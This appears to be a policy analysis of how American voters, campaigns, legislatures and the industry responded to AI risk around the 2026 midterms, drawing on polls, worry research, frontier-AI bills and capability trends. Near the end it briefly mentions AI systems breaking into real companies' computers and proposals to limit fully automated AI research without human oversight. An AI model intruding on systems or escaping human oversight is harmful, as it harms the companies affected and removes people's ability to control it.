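Hardly anyone voted mainly because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an analysis for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites a New York Times/Siena poll published about six weeks after Coxon's post. Less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote, tying the subject for 19th place. The economy came first, with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

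A question that allows only one answer measures whether people rank AI above issues such as the economy. If every voter ranked AI second, it would score zero. The low figures are compatible with widespread concern about AI, but they show that very few people ranked it first.

These polls can't show whether alarm about AI rose in September and faded by October, which would be evidence of fragmentation, without results for the same question from before Coxon's post. The longer trend is upwards. Hashim and colleagues say that AI affected almost nobody's vote in 2024, but that in the battleground states in 2026 it ranked above crime, gun policy and racism.

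A small group of voters can matter if they care enough. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of pro-safety campaign groups, describes politics as bringing together people who feel strongly, even when they are few. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which can swing elections although most people rank other issues higher. If 110 million people vote in a midterm, 0.5% is 550,000 people, about 23 times as many as signed the main petition to save GPT-4o.

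Political campaigns evidently thought that talking about holding technology companies accountable would win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on the subject, at a cost of perhaps $60 million. It found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned the big technology companies. Campaigns usually test a message on voters before paying to broadcast it, so the spending is fairly good evidence that the message worked in testing. However, Tech Oversight advocates tighter rules on the industry, and its count includes any advertisement about technology companies and their political influence.

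The most common theme in these advertisements was that technology companies and their data centers raised the cost of living, or that the companies bought favors in Washington. Most of the advertisements had little to do with losing control of AI. In an unusual one in Montana, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

### Does one worry drive out another?

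If people can worry about only so much, anger over electricity bills might leave less room for fear of catastrophe. Psychologists call this idea the "finite pool of worry". *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Elke Weber, 2006) discusses research on farmers in Argentina who became more worried about politics and less worried about the climate, although the climate had become no safer.

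Later evidence has mostly gone against the idea of a finite pool of worry. *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, before and during the pandemic, and found that their concern about climate change barely declined. *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Matthew Sisco and colleagues, 2023) found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic, which may explain why the idea seems right. But being more worried about COVID-19 did not make them less worried about the climate.

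Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as biased algorithms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

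The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, so they can't show the effects of months of competing news coverage. They also tested only one direction of the crowding-out argument well, because critics feared that attention to extinction would displace concern about bias. A campaigner on AI risk would want to know about the opposite direction, such as whether a year of data-center advertisements makes people think less about extinction.

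People have limited attention, even if they can worry about many things at once. A legislature can debate only so many bills in a week, and a person can attend only one meeting at a time. A feed that shows people a new outrage every day could therefore make them less likely to act on AI, even if they stay just as worried about it. But complaints about one effect of AI may draw attention to others, because someone who attends a meeting about AI's effect on electricity bills can hear about other dangers there.

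### Petitions, protests and data centers

Experts and industry insiders produced much of the organized action aimed directly at catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement the day before Anthropic's initial public offering in November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The statement accused the company of taking severe risks, and more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. The offering went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, a record. A broader petition from October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. It had more than 100,000 signatures by the end of 2025.

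Until then, street protests about extinction had been tiny. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and a handful of others did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. These protests got some press coverage but were no larger than the vigil for GPT-4o.

Opposition to data centers is much larger. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) writes that voters sided with opponents of data centers on 40 of 41 local measures in November. The winning measures included temporary halts and bans, and Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. By March 2025, the research project Data Center Watch had already counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states and estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion over two years.

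This counts against displacement. Getting a measure onto a local ballot takes volunteers who collect signatures, sit through planning meetings and talk to their neighbors, the activities that displacement should reduce first. A country without smartphones might have had even more such groups, but Americans clearly still know how to form them.

Opposition to data centers is weaker evidence that people are responding to AI risk. A data center uses water and power, makes noise and may raise bills, so people who are indifferent to extinction can still have good reasons to vote against one. As with the laws on AI companions, people organized most readily against harm they could see.

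Their success could slow AI development whatever their reasons. Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-center capacity. Whether that reduces the danger depends on where the chips go instead. A delay in Georgia would gain little time if the same company built in another country with fewer rules.

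Turnout in November 2026 is a poor measure of Americans' response to AI, because fewer than one voter in 200 named AI as their main issue. Earlier midterms are evidence against a general collapse in participation. About 37% of eligible Americans voted in 2014, compared with roughly 50% in 2018 and 46% in 2022, while social media and smartphones were becoming nearly universal. Polarized, angry elections probably drove much of the increase, which is more consistent with feeds agitating people than with feeds pacifying them.

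### Rival readings of the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, taking 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The briefing describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January, with more hearings and subpoenas.

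Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centers helped shape key races. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who sponsors one of the main AI bills, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

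WilmerHale and Hashim disagree less than they seem to, because a subject can be prominent in a campaign and high on the winners' agenda without having changed many votes. The larger claims are harder to check, because almost any message the winning party used will look successful in a national landslide. To separate the effect of AI from that of the landslide, someone would need to compare similar districts where Democrats did and did not advertise about AI. Several of these interpretations also serve the interests of the people offering them. Trahan is trying to pass a bill, and law firms sell advice on congressional investigations.

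Hashim's reading is the most convincing, partly because it agrees with the polls. It also complicates the idea that public pressure produces AI policy. Politicians had noticed the public's concern about AI, since they ran ads about it, but they won their seats in a landslide that was mainly about the economy. Strong AI legislation became much more likely as a side effect.

### What governments have passed and proposed

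California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI that mostly require large developers to publish information and report accidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares all three laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the newest. The main federal proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

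| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
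| Revised FRONTIER Act | Federal proposal | Outside verification of models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability for harm that models do to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act is the first of these to address the pace of development directly. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models improve and to maintain a set level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people.

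None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a sharp change from 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, still sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors had given that up by December. In under 18 months, policy moved towards what voters said they wanted, which is some evidence of democratic responsiveness.

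The same bill shows how the subject could split along party lines. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the July version. Trahan led the December version, which Obernolte had not formally joined, though the two were still talking. Only the SAFE AI Act had support from both parties, and it had a single Republican backer. So far the public response doesn't look very partisan. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, announced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, proposed banning superintelligence. A Trump-backed campaign group attacked Democrats for their links to data centers. But if Democrats become the party of AI rules, many Republican voters may turn against those rules, as they did with rules on carbon emissions.

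### Campaign money on both sides

Governments may respond weakly to AI risk because rich companies and slow institutions obstruct them, rather than because engagement-maximizing products distract the public. If so, a more attentive public would have achieved little more.

The best-known evidence that money outweighs public opinion comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 policy changes that national surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and compared whether each was adopted within four years with the views of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income and major interest groups. Middle-income people's views had almost no effect on whether a policy was adopted once they controlled for the views of the other two groups.

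Critics point out that middle-income and wealthy Americans usually want the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the wealthy got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. *Testing Inferences About American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used simulations to show that the original method tends to underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. When two groups' opinions overlap this much, it is hard to determine statistically which group the government is following.

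Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public favored a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. This result is more useful for AI because it doesn't depend on separating the rich from everyone else. Rules on frontier AI would be a change, so opponents can block them by stopping a bill at any one stage.

The AI industry tried to buy influence in 2026, with poor results. Its main campaign group was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the group launched with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million. It reported no new donations in the third quarter,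 and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after a backlash from OpenAI staff.

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, in a race for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In November the group lost in South Carolina, in what Hashim calls the only competitive race it entered.

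Hashim says that pro-safety groups "won big", but any group that mostly backed Democrats would have a good record in a Democratic landslide. The money behind these groups also came partly from inside the AI industry, so they were not a spontaneous movement of worried citizens. Anthropic funds Public First, and Hashim and Irwin say that employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic put money into opposing Leading the Future. Public opinion made the industry's position hard to sell, but the election might have gone very differently if the public had been just as worried and AI workers had not.

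Companies can also weaken a bill after the public's attention has moved on. In September 2024, California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to test their models for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. Many AI companies and investors had lobbied against it. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law cut this to $1 million. It is hard to know how much of this was due to lobbying and how much to officials' own doubts. But the details of a fine get much less public attention than whether to have a law, and a company's lawyers can concentrate on them.

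### Congress, the president and the calendar

Coxon's post gave AI risk more public attention than it had ever had, but Congress still did not vote. In mid-September, the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). One was by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

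Although a week or two is a short time for a legislature to act, especially just before an election, the pattern fits an institutional bottleneck better than public indifference. Members had noticed the danger and written bills, and committees had approved some of them, but the bills lacked floor time, which party leaders control.

A minority in the Senate can block most bills that have fewer than 60 supporters, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans to join them. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that the president can also veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. On WilmerHale's figures, even if every Democrat voted in favor, an override would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

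Hashim still expects a strong bill to pass in the first few months of 2027. He reasons that Republicans will be more willing to defy Donald Trump after such a defeat, that AI companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump himself might sign. Each of these is possible, but his forecast depends on several of them happening within a few months of one another, so it deserves more doubt than he gives it.

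The federal government can also act without Congress, and it has started to. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Less than two months later, it gave frontier developers until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect make the administration's current practice law. Without such a law, a president can drop the practice as quickly as he adopted it. Security officials may have been reacting more to the year's AI break-ins than to voters, in which case public passivity would have had little effect on the government's response.

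Speed may be the tightest limit. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached 27 hours. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. If the trend continued:

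- 18 months would contain 18 / 3.6 = 5 doublings;
- five doublings multiply the length of task by 2⁵ = 32;
- 27 hours would become 27 × 32 = 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The trend may not last that long, and METR warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The draft law would also let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model almost immediately. But legislators would be writing detailed rules in early 2027 for systems that nobody will use until the second half of 2028. Even a well-informed public that didn't use engagement-maximizing apps would have this problem, because drafting rules, hiring inspectors and giving companies time to comply all take months.

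### Would the response have been stronger without these products?

The events of 2026 rule out the most extreme form of the claim, in which satisfied users never object to anything. A weaker form could still be true, because the danger also grew. AI systems had broken into real companies' computers, and AI executives were talking about extinction. Even a badly weakened public would probably have responded more to this than it did to AI risk in 2023.

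The public response a government sees is roughly how alarming events are multiplied by how readily people react to them. If events became three times as alarming while people became a third less ready to react, the response would still double, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. Observers would see the public becoming more active, even though the response would have tripled if people had stayed as ready to react as before.

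Engagement-maximizing products could also have strengthened the response to AI risk. Many people first saw Coxon's warning on a feed, and the 2020 Facebook trial suggests that people who had quit Facebook were less likely to hear it. It is unclear whether a society without feeds would have heard the warning. Newspapers and television would have had larger audiences, and might have covered AI risk earlier or ignored it.

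Lost attention also matters only if it could have changed policy. In September 2026, more pressure on legislators who had already written bills might have done little. It might have done a lot in 2024, when one governor's decision ended SB 1047 and, as Newton writes, most people still dismissed extinction as a fantasy. The harm could therefore have been a delay, and a delay of even a year in public alarm would have spanned more than three of METR's doublings. Nobody has shown that feeds or chatbots caused such a delay, and the absence of any serious AI accident in those years is a simpler explanation for why people were not yet alarmed.
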